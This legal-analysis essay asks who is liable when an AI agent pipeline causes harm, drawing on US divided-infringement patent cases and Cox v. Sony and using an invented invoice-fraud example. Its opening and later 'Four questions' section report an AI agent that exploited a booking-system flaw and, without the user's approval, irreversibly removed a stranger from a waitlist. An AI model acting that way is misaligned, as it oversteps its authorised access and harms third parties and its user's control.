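# Who Answers When an AI Agent's Harmful Action Is Split Across Several Parties

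## How one harmful action is divided among several parties

In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC News reported that a man's AI agent had broken into a gym's booking system. The agent used a security flaw to reserve classes months beyond the normal limit, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), and when the man asked it to move him up a waitlist, it removed a stranger from the queue. The next day the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government cyber security agency, noted that the man had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it.

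An AI agent is a program that gives a task to a language model and uses other software, such as search engines, email and payment systems, to carry out the steps the model suggests. Separate companies often run the program, the model and the other software. When the result does harm, each company may have contributed only part of it, often through a service it also supplies to honest customers. Who should answer for the harm is unsettled in law and in AI governance. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* lists a model maker, a cloud provider, a company that customised and deployed the agent, and the user who gave it the task as parties who might share responsibility. The question includes both who should pay after the harm and who should have noticed what was happening beforehand and refused to continue.

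### The pipeline

A pipeline is the chain of programs and services that carries out one task for a user. The user is the person or organisation that sets the task. The orchestrator is the program that splits the task into steps and assigns them, and also the party running that program. A model provider runs the language model and answers requests sent to it. A tool provider runs an outside service that the agent calls.

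*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) follows a task around this loop. The user describes what they want in ordinary language. The orchestrator adds what it has on record about the situation and a list of the tools it can use, and sends all this to the model. The model returns text, which may include an instruction to use one of the tools. Nothing has happened in the world yet, because the model only produces text. The orchestrator has to accept the instruction and send a request to the tool, and the tool provider's system has to allow it. The orchestrator then accepts or rejects what comes back and reports the result to the model, which suggests another step, and the loop continues.

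The chain can be longer if the orchestrator passes subtasks to agents that other companies built. Anita Srinivasan, in a June 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, points out that the orchestrator may pick those agents while the task is running, so that no human chose the combination. The company that deployed the orchestrator may not know which agents took part.

Each party's place in the loop determines what it sees. The user knows why they want the task done, which nobody else can observe directly, but sees the intermediate steps only if the orchestrator displays them. The orchestrator has the fullest record because every request and result passes through it. The model has only the text that arrives with each request. Burgess describes these exchanges as stateless, meaning that the model keeps no memory of earlier ones, so the orchestrator determines whether the model receives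 the whole history of the task or a single fragment. The company running the model, unlike the model itself, can compare many requests from one account if it keeps records. A tool provider usually sees the request made to its own tool.

Tools get a narrow view partly by design. The Model Context Protocol is a set of technical rules for connecting agents to outside tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) calls it the industry standard and reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the software kits that implement it. One of the protocol's design principles is that a tool's server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The full history stays with the host, the application on the orchestrator's side. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which connects agents to one another, likewise lets them cooperate without revealing their plans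 or how their tools work. This isolation protects the user's privacy. For example, it keeps a calendar service from reading a medical question that the user asked the same assistant a minute earlier. But it also keeps a tool provider from learning what its step is for.

Even the orchestrator's record has gaps. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that tools may operate outside the boundary of what the system monitors. The orchestrator may therefore record only what it asked for and what came back. In one of the guide's scenarios, several agents approve payments together. One plans, one retrieves information and one executes, each within a limited scope. When a payment goes wrong, the scattered logs make it hard to work out which agent caused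 the error.

Burgess argues that every party downstream of a request is free to refuse it. The model provider need not answer a prompt, and the orchestrator need not act on the reply. He therefore places the ultimate responsibility for an agent on its owner, and a final responsibility on the user for having used the chain at all. This is persuasive about who can stop a harmful action but weaker about who is to blame, because the power to refuse helps little if the party holding it cannot tell a bad request from a good one. Burgess grants that the ability to refuse is typically limited with tools, and that terms and conditions usually put the risk of using them on the user.

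### An invoice fraud in four steps

In an invented example, a fraudster wants a firm to pay a supplier's invoice into the wrong bank account. A different company performs each of the four steps involved.

| Step | Performed by | Everyday lawful use | What that company sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out who pays the firm's bills | Search provider | Suppliers and salespeople look this up constantly | One query about a business contact |
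| Draft a polite notice of changed bank details | Model provider | Any business that changes banks needs such a letter | A request for routine correspondence |
| Send the notice | Email provider | Ordinary business email | One message to one recipient |
| Receive the money | Payment provider | Every paid invoice | A transfer that the payer authorised |

The composite of these steps is theft. Yet a supplier that really had changed banks would go through the same four steps, possibly in the same words. The difference is that in the fraud, the sender is not the supplier named in the notice, a fact missing from the table. The third step, sending a false notice to get money, is already attempted fraud for anyone who knows the notice is false, but the email company does not know that.

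Suppose first that an honest company runs the orchestrator as, say, a general office assistant, and the user is the fraudster. The user claims to handle a supplier's accounts and asks the assistant to tell a customer about the new bank details. The company's program splits the job and calls the services, so the company has a record of the steps in one place. But it has no proof of who the user is. It could ask for proof, or hold the message until somebody at the supplier confirms the change, though that would annoy many genuine suppliers. The user can also break up the record by asking for the contact on Monday and the letter on Thursday, or by using two different assistants.

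In the other version, the fraudster writes and runs the orchestrator himself and buys search, model access, email and payment services from four companies. Real attackers had used a similar arrangement by late 2025. The fraudster can delete any safety check in the orchestrator. He also has the only complete record, while each honest party has only the part shown in its row of the table.

The effect of making the orchestrator responsible for everything depends greatly on who the orchestrator is. Such a rule would give the office-assistant company a strong reason to check its users, but it would achieve very little against the fraudster who runs his own program, since he was already breaking the law. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, raise the related objection that holding the orchestrator alone liable gives nobody an incentive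 to improve the agents working under it.

### Kinds of liability

Direct liability is liability for one's own wrongdoing. The fraudster is directly liable in both versions, but the firm may be unable to recover its loss from him if he has disappeared. An honest company can also be directly liable for its own carelessness, even though the harm came through something the agent did. Gabison and Xian, who write mainly about US law, describe two forms of this. Negligent hiring is choosing an agent without reasonable checks, and negligent supervision is failing to take reasonable care in monitoring or controlling it. Some lawyers favour strict liability, under which a company is liable however careful it was. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that US courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law, at least if the courts regard AI as socially useful.

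Secondary liability is liability for helping or encouraging somebody else's wrong. The email provider helped the fraudster, in that the notice would not have arrived without it. Courts generally require more before holding a helper liable, often some knowledge of the wrong or an intention that it should happen. This is hard to show in a pipeline, because each party has only a little of the relevant knowledge.

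Attribution treats one party's step as the act of another. For example, an employer has to pay when an employee injures someone in the course of the job, which lawyers call vicarious liability. Gabison and Xian class this as a form of secondary liability because it arises from the relationship, not from any wrongdoing by the employer. They add that it does not normally cover independent contractors, and that courts look at the contract and the hiring party's degree of control to decide whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor. The difference between helping and attribution matters when an act is divided. If a court attributes the searching, drafting and sending to the fraudster, then he performed the whole fraud, and nobody has to prove what the search company knew. Without attribution, there may be no single party who committed the whole fraud.

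Joint and several liability lets the injured person recover the full loss from any one of several responsible parties. If the firm lost $40,000, and a court found both the fraudster and the office-assistant company responsible, the firm could collect all $40,000 from the company, which would then have to pursue the fraudster for his share. Gabison and Xian expect this rule to appeal to courts in cases with many agents, because working out each party's contribution is slow and requires experts on each side. The evidence needed to work it out may not exist. Srinivasan argues that without a record of what passed between agents at each handoff, an injured person would find it nearly impossible to prove which of them caused the harm.

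### Four questions

The facts of these cases vary widely, but we can sort them by asking the same four questions about each, namely who performed each step, who could see the whole action, who could have stopped it, and to whom the law attributes it.

In the Australian case, according to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, the user asked for a better place on the waitlist. He was running OpenClaw, a freely configurable agent program, reportedly with Anthropic's Claude as the model. The agent sent the cancellation, and the gym's booking software carried it out. Four parties contributed if one counts the makers of the model and of the booking software, and the user himself ran the orchestrator.

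The agent's own record came closest to showing the whole action. The user learned of the removal afterwards, when the agent told him he had moved from fourth place to third. The booking software received a request to cancel a place but could not detect that it came from the wrong person, because it lacked adequate authorisation checks.

Several parties could have stopped the cancellation. The booking company could have made its software check whose place a customer was cancelling. The user could have required the agent to ask before acting, as the Australian Signals Directorate recommends when other people's services are involved. The model might also have declined, since OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the latest models from the leading laboratories usually reject such behaviour. He added that nobody had specified which model the user had chosen.

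It is unclear who is responsible, since neither Axios nor Information Age reported any legal claim. The facts rest largely on what the man told ABC News, which called him Andrew. Many readers doubted his story because he works for a company that sells AI products to businesses.

Even if the story is accurate, it is an easier case than the invoice fraud because one step, cancelling a stranger's place, was clearly wrong by itself. A single check at that step would have prevented the harm, even if no one saw the other steps. The invoice fraud has no such step, so each of the four companies could examine its own part carefully and find nothing wrong.

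Patent law is a useful starting point for that harder kind of case, because courts have had to rule on patented methods whose steps are divided among several parties and are each lawful on their own. A method patent covers a sequence of steps, and only performing the full sequence infringes it. A company can therefore perform most of the steps, leave the last one to its customers, and argue that nobody has infringed. US courts have responded to this argument with the single-entity rule, under which a method patent is infringed only if one party performs every step or the law attributes the others' steps to that party.

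## Akamai v. Limelight: when several parties' steps count as one party's act

Karshtedt (2018), in *Divided Infringement, Economics, and the Common Law*, illustrates divided infringement with a hypothetical patented method for using a door: install the door, put a key in the lock, turn the key, twist the handle and push. If a company installs the door and hands a homeowner the keys, she does not infringe by opening it, because she did not perform the first step. The company performed only that step. Together they carried out the whole method, but Karshtedt writes that before August 2015 the company could not have been liable on these facts.

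Infringement requires every step because the inventor owns only the combination. Keys and door handles are older than the patent, and anyone may still use them. The US Supreme Court relied on this principle in *Limelight Networks, Inc. v. Akamai Technologies, Inc.* (2014). Direct infringement is also a strict-liability wrong, so a company can commit it without knowing about the patent. If a single step were enough, many ordinary businesses could be infringing with no way of knowing it.

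### The litigation, 2006 to 2014

In the late 1990s Tom Leighton, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Danny Lewin, a doctoral student there, worked out a way to keep busy websites from overloading their servers. *Eliminating the Single-Entity Rule in Joint Infringement Cases* (Aiken, 2015) explains that copies of a page's large files, such as pictures and videos, sit on servers around the country. A visitor's browser fetches the files from those servers and the page itself from the website's own server. Somebody first has to "tag" the files so that the page directs the browser to the right place. MIT owned the patent, and Leighton and Lewin founded Akamai to sell the service.

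Limelight, a competitor, sold a similar service but left the tagging to its customers. Akamai and MIT sued in 2006, and a jury awarded them more than $40 million. Limelight's best defence came from two decisions of the Federal Circuit, the court that hears US patent appeals.

The Federal Circuit's *BMC Resources, Inc. v. Paymentech, L.P.* (2007) concerned BMC's patent on paying bills by telephone with a debit card and no PIN. Paymentech, a payment processor, received the caller's card details from a merchant and passed them to a debit network. The network passed them to the caller's bank, which approved the payment and charged the account. The court held that Paymentech had not infringed, because it did not direct or control the network or the bank. BMC had evidence that Paymentech sent data to the network, but not that it also gave instructions for using the data. The court added that a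 company could not avoid liability by contracting out a step, since it would be unfair for the "mastermind" to go free. Companies that only dealt with each other at arm's length were not liable for one another's steps.

The second decision, the Federal Circuit's *Muniauction, Inc. v. Thomson Corp.* (2008), overturned an award of about $77 million over a patented method of auctioning bonds online. Thomson ran the auction system, but bidders performed one of the patented steps by typing in their own bids. Thomson decided who could use the system and taught bidders how to use it, but the court held that this was too little control to make Thomson responsible for the bidders' step.

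Limelight was in nearly the same position with its customers. The trial judge had at first let the verdict stand but now set it aside, and a Federal Circuit panel agreed in 2010. The panel would have held Limelight responsible for the tagging only if the customers were its agents or owed it a contractual duty to tag. Limelight did tell customers in its contracts to tag the files they wanted it to store, but the panel did not think this gave Limelight control over the customers.

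In 2012 the full Federal Circuit, with five judges dissenting, left the single-entity rule in place and relied instead on inducement, a form of secondary liability for encouraging infringement. Under its new rule, a company that knew of the patent, performed some steps and encouraged others to perform the rest could be liable even if nobody had infringed directly. According to Karshtedt, the ruling also covered a company that performed no steps itself but intended two or more others to perform all of them between them.

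In 2014 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It held that no one can be liable for inducing an infringement that never happened, and under *Muniauction* none had happened. Justice Alito wrote that the 2012 rule gave courts no principled reason to find a defendant not liable if he paid someone to perform one step of a twelve-step process and no one performed the other eleven. The court also rejected comparisons with tort and criminal law, because a patent owner has rights only to the full set of steps.

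Akamai's side objected that this would let a company copy any method it liked by splitting the steps with someone it did not control. The Federal Circuit had acknowledged this problem in *BMC*, but replied that inventors could usually protect themselves by writing their patents around what a single party does. The Supreme Court acknowledged the concern too, but it blamed the Federal Circuit's own narrow reading of direct infringement in *Muniauction* and refused to distort the law of inducement to compensate. It declined to decide whether *Muniauction* was right and sent the case back, noting that the Federal Circuit was free to reconsider that question.

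The advice to draft better patents has no equivalent for victims of invoice fraud, because they cannot define the wrong in advance. Legislators can, and they can close some gaps by making a single party's step an offence in itself, as the law of attempted fraud already does.

### The tests of 2015

Another Federal Circuit panel ruled for Limelight before the full court reheard the case. In *Akamai Technologies, Inc. v. Limelight Networks, Inc.* (2015), the full court unanimously reinstated the jury's verdict. It kept the single-entity rule but widened the circumstances in which one party is responsible for another's steps. A party is responsible if it directs or controls the other, or if the two form a joint enterprise.

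A patent owner can prove direction or control in two ways. The older way is to show that the defendant acted through an agent or contracted with someone else to perform the step. The newer way, which I will call the conditioning test, is to show that the defendant both "conditions participation in an activity or receipt of a benefit" on someone else's performing a step and "establishes the manner or timing of that performance."

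A joint enterprise requires four things:

1. an agreement among the members, express or implied;
2. a common purpose for the group to carry out;
3. a shared financial interest in that purpose;
4. an equal voice in directing the enterprise, and so an equal right of control.

Each member of a joint enterprise answers for the others' steps as if it had performed them itself. The court overruled *Golden Hour* (2010) so far as it conflicted with this rule. In that case, as Aiken recounts, two companies had formed a partnership, made their programs work together and sold them as a unit. They escaped liability because neither controlled the other. Such cases are rare. Karshtedt finds that the joint-enterprise test would have mattered in only one of nearly a dozen divided-infringement cases over about ten years, *Golden Hour* itself.

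Akamai won on the conditioning test. For the first part, the Federal Circuit relied on the standard contract that every Limelight customer signed, which listed tagging among the customer's responsibilities. A customer who did not tag could not use the service. For the second part, the court relied on how closely Limelight managed the work. In its welcome letter, Limelight told each new customer that an account manager would lead the set-up, and gave the customer a server name to build into its web pages. Limelight also supplied step-by-step instructions, and the service would not work for anyone who failed to follow them. Its engineers helped with installation, tested the result and stayed available if problems came up. The court concluded that customers were not simply taking Limelight's guidance and acting independently.

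Limelight was still liable even though its customers were always free to give up the service and tag nothing. The court also said that facts outside its tests might justify attribution in future cases.

In a footnote, the court conceded that "vicarious liability" was the wrong name for its approach. An employer who pays for a driver's carelessness is answering for the driver's wrong, but Limelight's customers had committed no wrong. The court attributed their lawful acts to Limelight, and found infringement only by combining those acts with Limelight's own. This makes patent law useful for thinking about harm that results from a combination of harmless steps.

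In other respects *Akamai* was an easy case. The customers tagged the content and Limelight performed the other steps, but Limelight had designed the division of work and could see all of it. Either side could have stopped. A search company that answers one query for a fraudster is much further removed from the whole act than any party in *Akamai* was.

### Luggage locks and a looser test

The Federal Circuit soon applied the conditioning test to relationships in which one party managed the other much less closely. In *Eli Lilly v. Teva* (2017), the patent covered a chemotherapy regimen in which doctors gave patients a drug and vitamin B12, while the patients took folic acid on the doctors' guidance. The court attributed the patients' step to the doctors. IPWatchdog's *In Travel Sentry v. Tropp, CAFC recognizes broad scope of attribution* explains that the patent owner did not have to show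 that doctors checked on their patients or threatened to withhold treatment.

*Travel Sentry v. Tropp*, decided in December 2017, went further. David Tropp held two patents on a method of inspecting airline luggage. Travellers get a lock that opens with either a combination or a master key. Security officers look for an identifying mark on the lock, open it with the master key if they need to inspect the bag, and lock it again. Travel Sentry ran a similar system with the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the US agency that screens luggage. According to the law firm Foley, a 2003 memorandum said that Travel Sentry would provide 1,500 master keys and the TSA would use them "whenever practicable." The TSA faced no penalty for ignoring the memorandum, and either side could end it at any time.

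The trial judge thought Travel Sentry clearly did not control the TSA, a federal agency. Morgan Lewis' *Federal Circuit Clarifies Akamai Standard for Divided Infringement* (2017) reports that the judge found no evidence that the company had any influence on how the TSA carried out the method. Because the TSA cooperated voluntarily, the judge did not treat its steps as Travel Sentry's.

The appeals court disagreed, mainly because it described the benefit differently. The trial judge had taken the relevant activity to be the luggage screening that Congress requires, which the TSA would carry out with or without Travel Sentry. The appeals court looked to the memorandum instead and defined the benefit more narrowly, as being able to open marked bags without breaking the locks, which the TSA could do only with Travel Sentry's keys. IPBiz's *Appellant Tropp prevails at CAFC in Travel Sentry case*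 (2017) quotes the judges on what they saw as the common thread in *Akamai*, *Eli Lilly* and this case. In all three, someone who wanted a benefit could get it only by performing steps that the defendant had identified, on the defendant's terms.

The judges found further support in Travel Sentry's power to stop or limit what the TSA was doing. The company could end the memorandum, stop replacing lost keys, or redesign its locks so that the old keys no longer worked.

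The law firm Benesch describes this as a broad application of the test, and it does seem to stretch the idea of a condition. The benefit is defined so narrowly that it is almost the same as the step, since the TSA gets to open a lock without damage if it opens the lock with the key. By that reasoning, the maker of nearly any product that works only when used as directed has "conditioned" a benefit on using it. The court held only that a reasonable jury could find that Travel Sentry had infringed. No jury had to decide, because the courts later found both patents invalid. The Federal Circuit affirmed that result in February 2022, as PCK's *Maker of Travel Locks Fails to Revive Patents on Appeal* reports, and the Supreme Court declined to hear Tropp's appeal the following year.

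Defendants still win some of these cases. Klarquist's *Patent Defenses*, a law firm's digest of rulings, lists a 2019 decision in favour of Booking Holdings in a suit by IBM. It also quotes a 2016 ruling that a patent owner must, at the start of the case, set out facts from which a court could reasonably infer direction, control or a joint enterprise. A firm cheated through an agent pipeline would struggle to do that without the other companies' logs.

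### The argument over the single-entity rule

The main argument for the rule is that it protects people who don't know what their customers or trading partners are doing. Lemley, O'Brien and colleagues (2005) made this argument in *Divided Infringement Claims*, two years before *BMC*, in which the Federal Circuit cited their article. Most of them practised at a law firm that had represented a company in litigation over a patent whose steps were divided among several parties. They grant that holding no one liable seems unfair at first, because it leaves the inventor with a right but no remedy.

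Their answer depends on the difference between direct and indirect infringement. Direct infringement requires no knowledge or intent, but it applies only to someone who performs every step. Indirect infringement covers people who did less, but the patent owner must prove that they intended the infringement or knew about it. If courts could add up the separate acts of unrelated companies, patent owners would have no reason to prove intent. They give the example of a patent on a faster way of sending data over the internet, which someone could carry out using a Dell computer and Verizon's telephone lines. Without the rule that one party must perform every step, the patent owner could sue both companies just for supplying equipment.

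This argument is at least as strong for agent pipelines. A search or email provider has millions of customers, and its services will be part of many actions it would never have agreed to. Making it liable for every combined action it contributed to, regardless of what it knew, would place a financial burden on general-purpose services.

Aiken, writing shortly before the 2015 ruling, thinks the courts should drop the rule. His best evidence is *Golden Hour*, where two sophisticated companies explicitly agreed to carry out a method together and neither was liable. He argues that the Patent Act forbids anyone to "use" a patented invention without permission and does not require one party to perform every step. In his view, the user of a method is the party who completes the last step, if that step achieves the method's intended result and could not have done so without the earlier steps. Patent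 law already treats whoever installs the final part of a physical product as having made the invention.

Aiken's proposal would close the loophole in *Akamai*, but in the invoice fraud it would strangely make the payment provider answer for the fraud, though the provider saw only an authorised transfer. The provider performs the last step, receiving the money, which achieves the purpose of the whole scheme and depends on every earlier step. One could defend this result because payment providers are well placed to delay suspicious transfers, but that defence is about who can easily prevent fraud and has little to do with who used the method.

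Karshtedt accepts attribution but doubts that the Federal Circuit has the right theory for it. Employers answer for their employees' acts because they can supervise them, but a manufacturer generally has no right to supervise its customers. He prefers the doctrine of innocent agency, under which a defendant answers for acts that it causes an innocent person to perform. If I ask you to walk across a field you have no reason to think is private, the trespass counts as mine. He writes that courts are comfortable attributing acts this way when the defendant knows more than the other person and has more control over the circumstances. He suspects that the conditioning test may be innocent agency under another name.

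His version suits agent pipelines better than the court's because it makes knowledge part of the reason for attribution. The fraudster knows that the supplier has not changed banks, and he is relying on the email provider not knowing this.

### The invoice fraud under each test

No published work appears to have applied divided infringement to agent pipelines. The nearest writing deals with related questions. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), for instance, discusses patents in connection with who counts as the inventor when an AI does much of the inventing. This section therefore applies the doctrine only by analogy, treating the four steps of the example as if they were the steps of a patented method. A court faced with a real invoice fraud would apply the law of fraud and negligence.

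In the first version, the fraudster writes and runs the orchestrator himself. He has a contract with each of the four companies, and each performs its step because he asked it to. This looks like the contracting-out that the court in *BMC* said could not protect a mastermind, which would make him the single responsible party. He might reply that the companies' standard terms let them refuse any request, so none of them owed him a particular search or letter. The conditioning test would probably still make him responsible, because a company that charges per request earns its fee only by doing what he asks, and he decides what to ask for and when.

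He also could not use Paymentech's defence that it had passed on data without instructions. A request to a language model usually contains both data and instructions in the same text. The supplier's name and the new account number are data, and "write a polite notice" is an instruction.

In the other version, where an honest company offers a general office assistant, the company and the fraudster might each answer for the whole. The company chose the services, wrote the requests and set their order. If its program also arranged the account that receives the money, all four steps are attributable to the company. If the fraudster opened that account himself, the company is one step short, as Limelight argued it was. All four steps are attributable to the fraudster in either case, because he engaged the company to do the job and its steps therefore count as his, along with any he took himself.

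A strict-liability rule copied from patent law could thus make the honest company answer for a fraud it knew nothing about. But fraud requires somebody to know that the notice is false. In the patent cases, courts attribute acts and don't need to attribute knowledge. The office-assistant company might therefore be treated as having performed every step and still lack the knowledge that makes the steps a fraud. The fraudster has that knowledge and the steps count as his, so he is the single responsible party in this version too. Dividing the job between two assistants would not help him, because both are working for him.

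The result is less clear if the user is honest as well. *Operational Agency* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material to produce the report. The user asked for something lawful and did not choose the method. The copying could be attributed to the user, who commissioned the report, or to the company running the system, if its program set the manner and timing of each agent's work. Attributing it to the company seems more faithful to *Akamai*, where the court gave considerable weight to who had decided how the steps would be performed.

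Neither version of the invoice fraud meets the joint-enterprise test. The four service companies want their fees and have no common purpose with the fraudster or equal voice in what he does. The test might fit two companies that build agents to work together, sell them as a package and share the revenue, as the *Golden Hour* partners did. Even they would not meet it if one could change the terms without asking the other.

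A US court recently decided who acts when an AI agent acts, though under computer-access law. Amazon had objected to Perplexity's AI browser, which used Amazon's site on customers' behalf. According to internetcases' *When the machine gets you in trouble*, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in August 2026 that the human user was the one accessing the site and that the browser was a tool. JOLT Digest points out that this depended on where the software ran. The assistant worked through the browser on the user's own computer, so Perplexity did not communicate directly with Amazon's servers. The court left open whether a provider's control over an agent could change the answer on other facts, and agents increasingly run on their providers' servers.

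### Call formats and usage terms

An agent can use a tool only by sending a request in the form the tool provider specifies. An email tool might require a recipient, a subject and a message, and reject anything else. On a literal reading of *Travel Sentry*, the provider is conditioning a benefit, because the orchestrator gets its email sent only if it performs a step the provider has identified, in the manner the provider has set.

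But this would attribute very little to the email provider. The provider requires only a message in its format, and an honest birthday greeting would meet that requirement as well as a false notice. It doesn't require the orchestrator to find out who pays the firm's bills or to lie about a bank account. In *Akamai*, by contrast, Limelight required its customers to perform one of the patented steps and performed all the others itself. The email provider would be responsible for its own step and perhaps for the handing over of a message, but not for the remaining steps.

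The provider of a more specialised tool could be in a position much like Limelight's. Suppose a company offers a service for announcing changes of bank details. The caller must give a supplier's name, the person who pays that supplier and a new account number. The service then writes the notice, sends it in the supplier's name and collects the payment, without asking for proof that the caller is the supplier. The company has set out every step of the composite and made its service conditional on the caller doing its share. A tool provider would also take on more responsibility if it told agents, in the tool's written description, which other tools to call first, since it would then be setting the order of steps outside its own service.

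The patent test concerns a benefit conditional on performing a step, whereas a model provider's usage terms mostly make access conditional on *not* doing certain things, such as committing fraud. A fraudster who breaks those terms is not acting as the provider directed. Some terms do require customers to act, for example by having a person review the output. These are conditions in the *Akamai* sense, but the steps they require are usually not part of the harm.

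An awkward exception arises if the office assistant sends nothing until the user clicks to approve the message. The approval is then one of the steps leading to the fraud, and the company has both required it and decided how it happens. The safeguard would therefore be slight evidence that the company directed the user. Courts could avoid this by not treating a safety check as part of the composite, and the 2015 ruling leaves room for that because it makes the answer depend on the facts of each case.

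The provider's right to close an account raises a similar difficulty. The judges in *Travel Sentry* treated the company's ability to cut off the TSA as a reason to attribute the TSA's steps to the company, though only to support a conclusion they had already reached on other grounds. If that ability were enough by itself, every model provider with a termination clause would answer for whatever its customers did, and a provider could lower its risk by giving up the power to stop them.

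## CloudofChange v. NCR and Cox v. Sony: when a service answers for its customers

Limelight was liable because it closely managed its customers' part of the work. Most online services exert little control over their customers, but anyone harmed by a customer can try to hold the service liable through attribution or secondary liability. US courts have narrowed both routes since late 2024.

These patent and copyright rulings do not govern negligence or product liability, so they would not decide a claim by the firm that lost money in the invoice fraud. But the companies involved mostly ran general services for many honest customers, as model and tool providers do, and the judges had to decide how much such a company must do or know before it is liable for a customer's act.

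### Who uses a hosted system

Centillion owned a patent on a system that gave telephone customers their billing records in electronic form. The telephone company's computers stored the records, prepared reports and sent them to the customer, whose own computer analysed them further. Qwest, a telephone company, ran the first three parts and offered its customers software for the fourth. The trial judge thought nobody had used the whole system, because Qwest did not control its customers' computers and the customers did not control Qwest's.

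On appeal, the Federal Circuit disagreed about the customers in *Centillion Data v. Qwest Comm* (2011). It held that a party "uses" a patented system by putting the whole system into service, which means controlling it and benefiting from it, even without physical control of every part. The court found that a customer who requested a report for particular dates did this by setting Qwest's computers to work and receiving the result. It found the same for customers who subscribed once and then got a report every month, because Qwest's computers would not have produced those reports without the subscription.

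Qwest built most of the system but did not use it. It never put the customers' computers into service, and the court said that supplying software for someone else to use is not the same as using it. The customers' use was not attributable to Qwest either, because each customer decided whether to install the software. The judges left open whether any customer had infringed and whether Qwest might have induced one to do so.

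*CloudofChange* applied this reasoning to a cloud service. The patent covered an online tool that lets shop owners design the screens on their own tills. NCR sold small businesses a similar product, NCR Silver, and hosted the software. The merchants downloaded an app, usually onto their own tablets, and agreed in their contracts to "maintain Internet access at your own expense." A jury found that NCR had wilfully infringed the patent and awarded $13.2 million.

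The trial judge accepted that the merchants were the ones using the system, but he attributed their use to NCR because its contract made them supply the internet connection, much as Limelight's contract had made its customers do the tagging. In *CloudofChange, LLC v. NCR Corporation* (2024), the Federal Circuit reversed and threw out the verdict. It held that the trial judge had focused on one part of the system, when he should have considered whether NCR directed the merchants to use the whole system. NCR did not make the merchants subscribe, download the app or build a screen, which they did "of their own accord."

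CloudofChange also argued that NCR benefited from the system through monthly fees, transaction data, product ideas and advertising. The Federal Circuit held that only the result described in the patent counted as a benefit, namely a till screen that the merchant had built or edited. The merchants got that benefit, as CloudofChange's own expert had conceded under cross-examination.

The ruling is narrower than it looks. CloudofChange had dropped every other theory, including the claim that NCR induced its merchants to infringe, which the trial judge said made its case difficult. Its patent also covered a system, while the patent in *Akamai* covered a method. The court explained that this was why the judges in *Akamai* could focus on the one step Limelight left to its customers. If CloudofChange had owned a patent on a method of building till screens, with connecting to the internet as one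 of the steps, NCR's contract would have looked much more like Limelight's.

### A hosted model as the system

Sending a prompt to a hosted model is very similar to ordering one of Qwest's reports. The customer writes a request, the provider's computers process it, and the result comes back. By analogy with *Centillion*, the fraudster who runs his own orchestrator is the one using the search, model, email and payment services, even though he owns none of their computers. He sets each of them to work, and he gets the stolen money. The model provider gets a fee and perhaps some data for improving its products, which is roughly what NCR got. (Fees still count under the 2015 conditioning test, as the fraudster's way of getting the provider to perform a step.)

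The monthly reports are the better comparison for agents that run unattended. Suppose a user tells an office assistant to check for unpaid invoices every Friday and chase the customers who owe money. On the court's reasoning, he is still using the system months later, even when he is not watching, because it would not be running without his instruction. That seems fair as long as the assistant does what he set it to do.

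This reasoning is much less convincing for the Australian gym customer, whose agent removed a stranger from a waitlist. Qwest's computers could only produce the kind of report the customer had ordered, whereas an agent chooses many of its own steps. If starting the program were enough to make the user responsible, he would answer for every step, including any he would have forbidden.

A model provider also shouldn't rely too heavily on NCR's victory, because the invoice fraud is a series of steps and so resembles a patented method more than a patented system. A provider that managed its customers' steps as closely as Limelight did could still be responsible for them. An ordinary model or email provider doesn't manage its customers that closely, so their steps are unlikely to be attributed to it.

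### Cox v. Sony

In 2013 and 2014, Sony and other record labels sent Cox Communications, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices that its subscribers were sharing music illegally. Cox had a 13-strike policy that began with polite warnings. The law professor Tyler Ochoa reports in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that over those two years Cox ended 32 accounts for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for nonpayment.

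A jury awarded the labels $1 billion, just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered a new trial on the amount but agreed that Cox was liable for contributing to the infringement. In the court's view, Cox kept serving particular subscribers it knew were infringing because it did not want to lose the revenue.

On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that finding too. All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use its service for that purpose. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement by actively encouraging it, or that it sold a service "tailored" to infringement, meaning one without substantial or commercially significant lawful uses. Knowing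 that some customers infringe is not enough, even if the provider does little about it. Cox had warned and suspended subscribers, and people use internet access for many lawful purposes.

The two exceptions come from earlier cases, which the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) summarises. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that Sony was not liable for selling video recorders that some buyers used to copy television programmes illegally, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. In 2005 it held that Grokster, which distributed file-sharing software, was liable because the company had promoted the software for infringing copyright.

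Ochoa objects that the majority treated a service like a product. Sony sold a video recorder and had no further contact with the buyer, so it could not know which buyers were infringing. A service provider deals with its customers continually and can learn which of them are misusing the service. The objection is even stronger against a model provider, because its computers generate the letter that the fraudster sends, whereas Cox only carried its subscribers' data.

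Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, reached the same result on a narrower ground. She would have kept a third kind of liability, for aiding and abetting, which requires intent to help the wrong succeed. Courts can sometimes infer that intent when a person knows that harm is substantially certain and acts anyway. But Cox knew only which connection somebody had used. It could not tell who in a household was responsible, or whether a neighbour had the Wi-Fi password. Cox also sold connections to universities, hospitals, and smaller internet providers with thousands of users.

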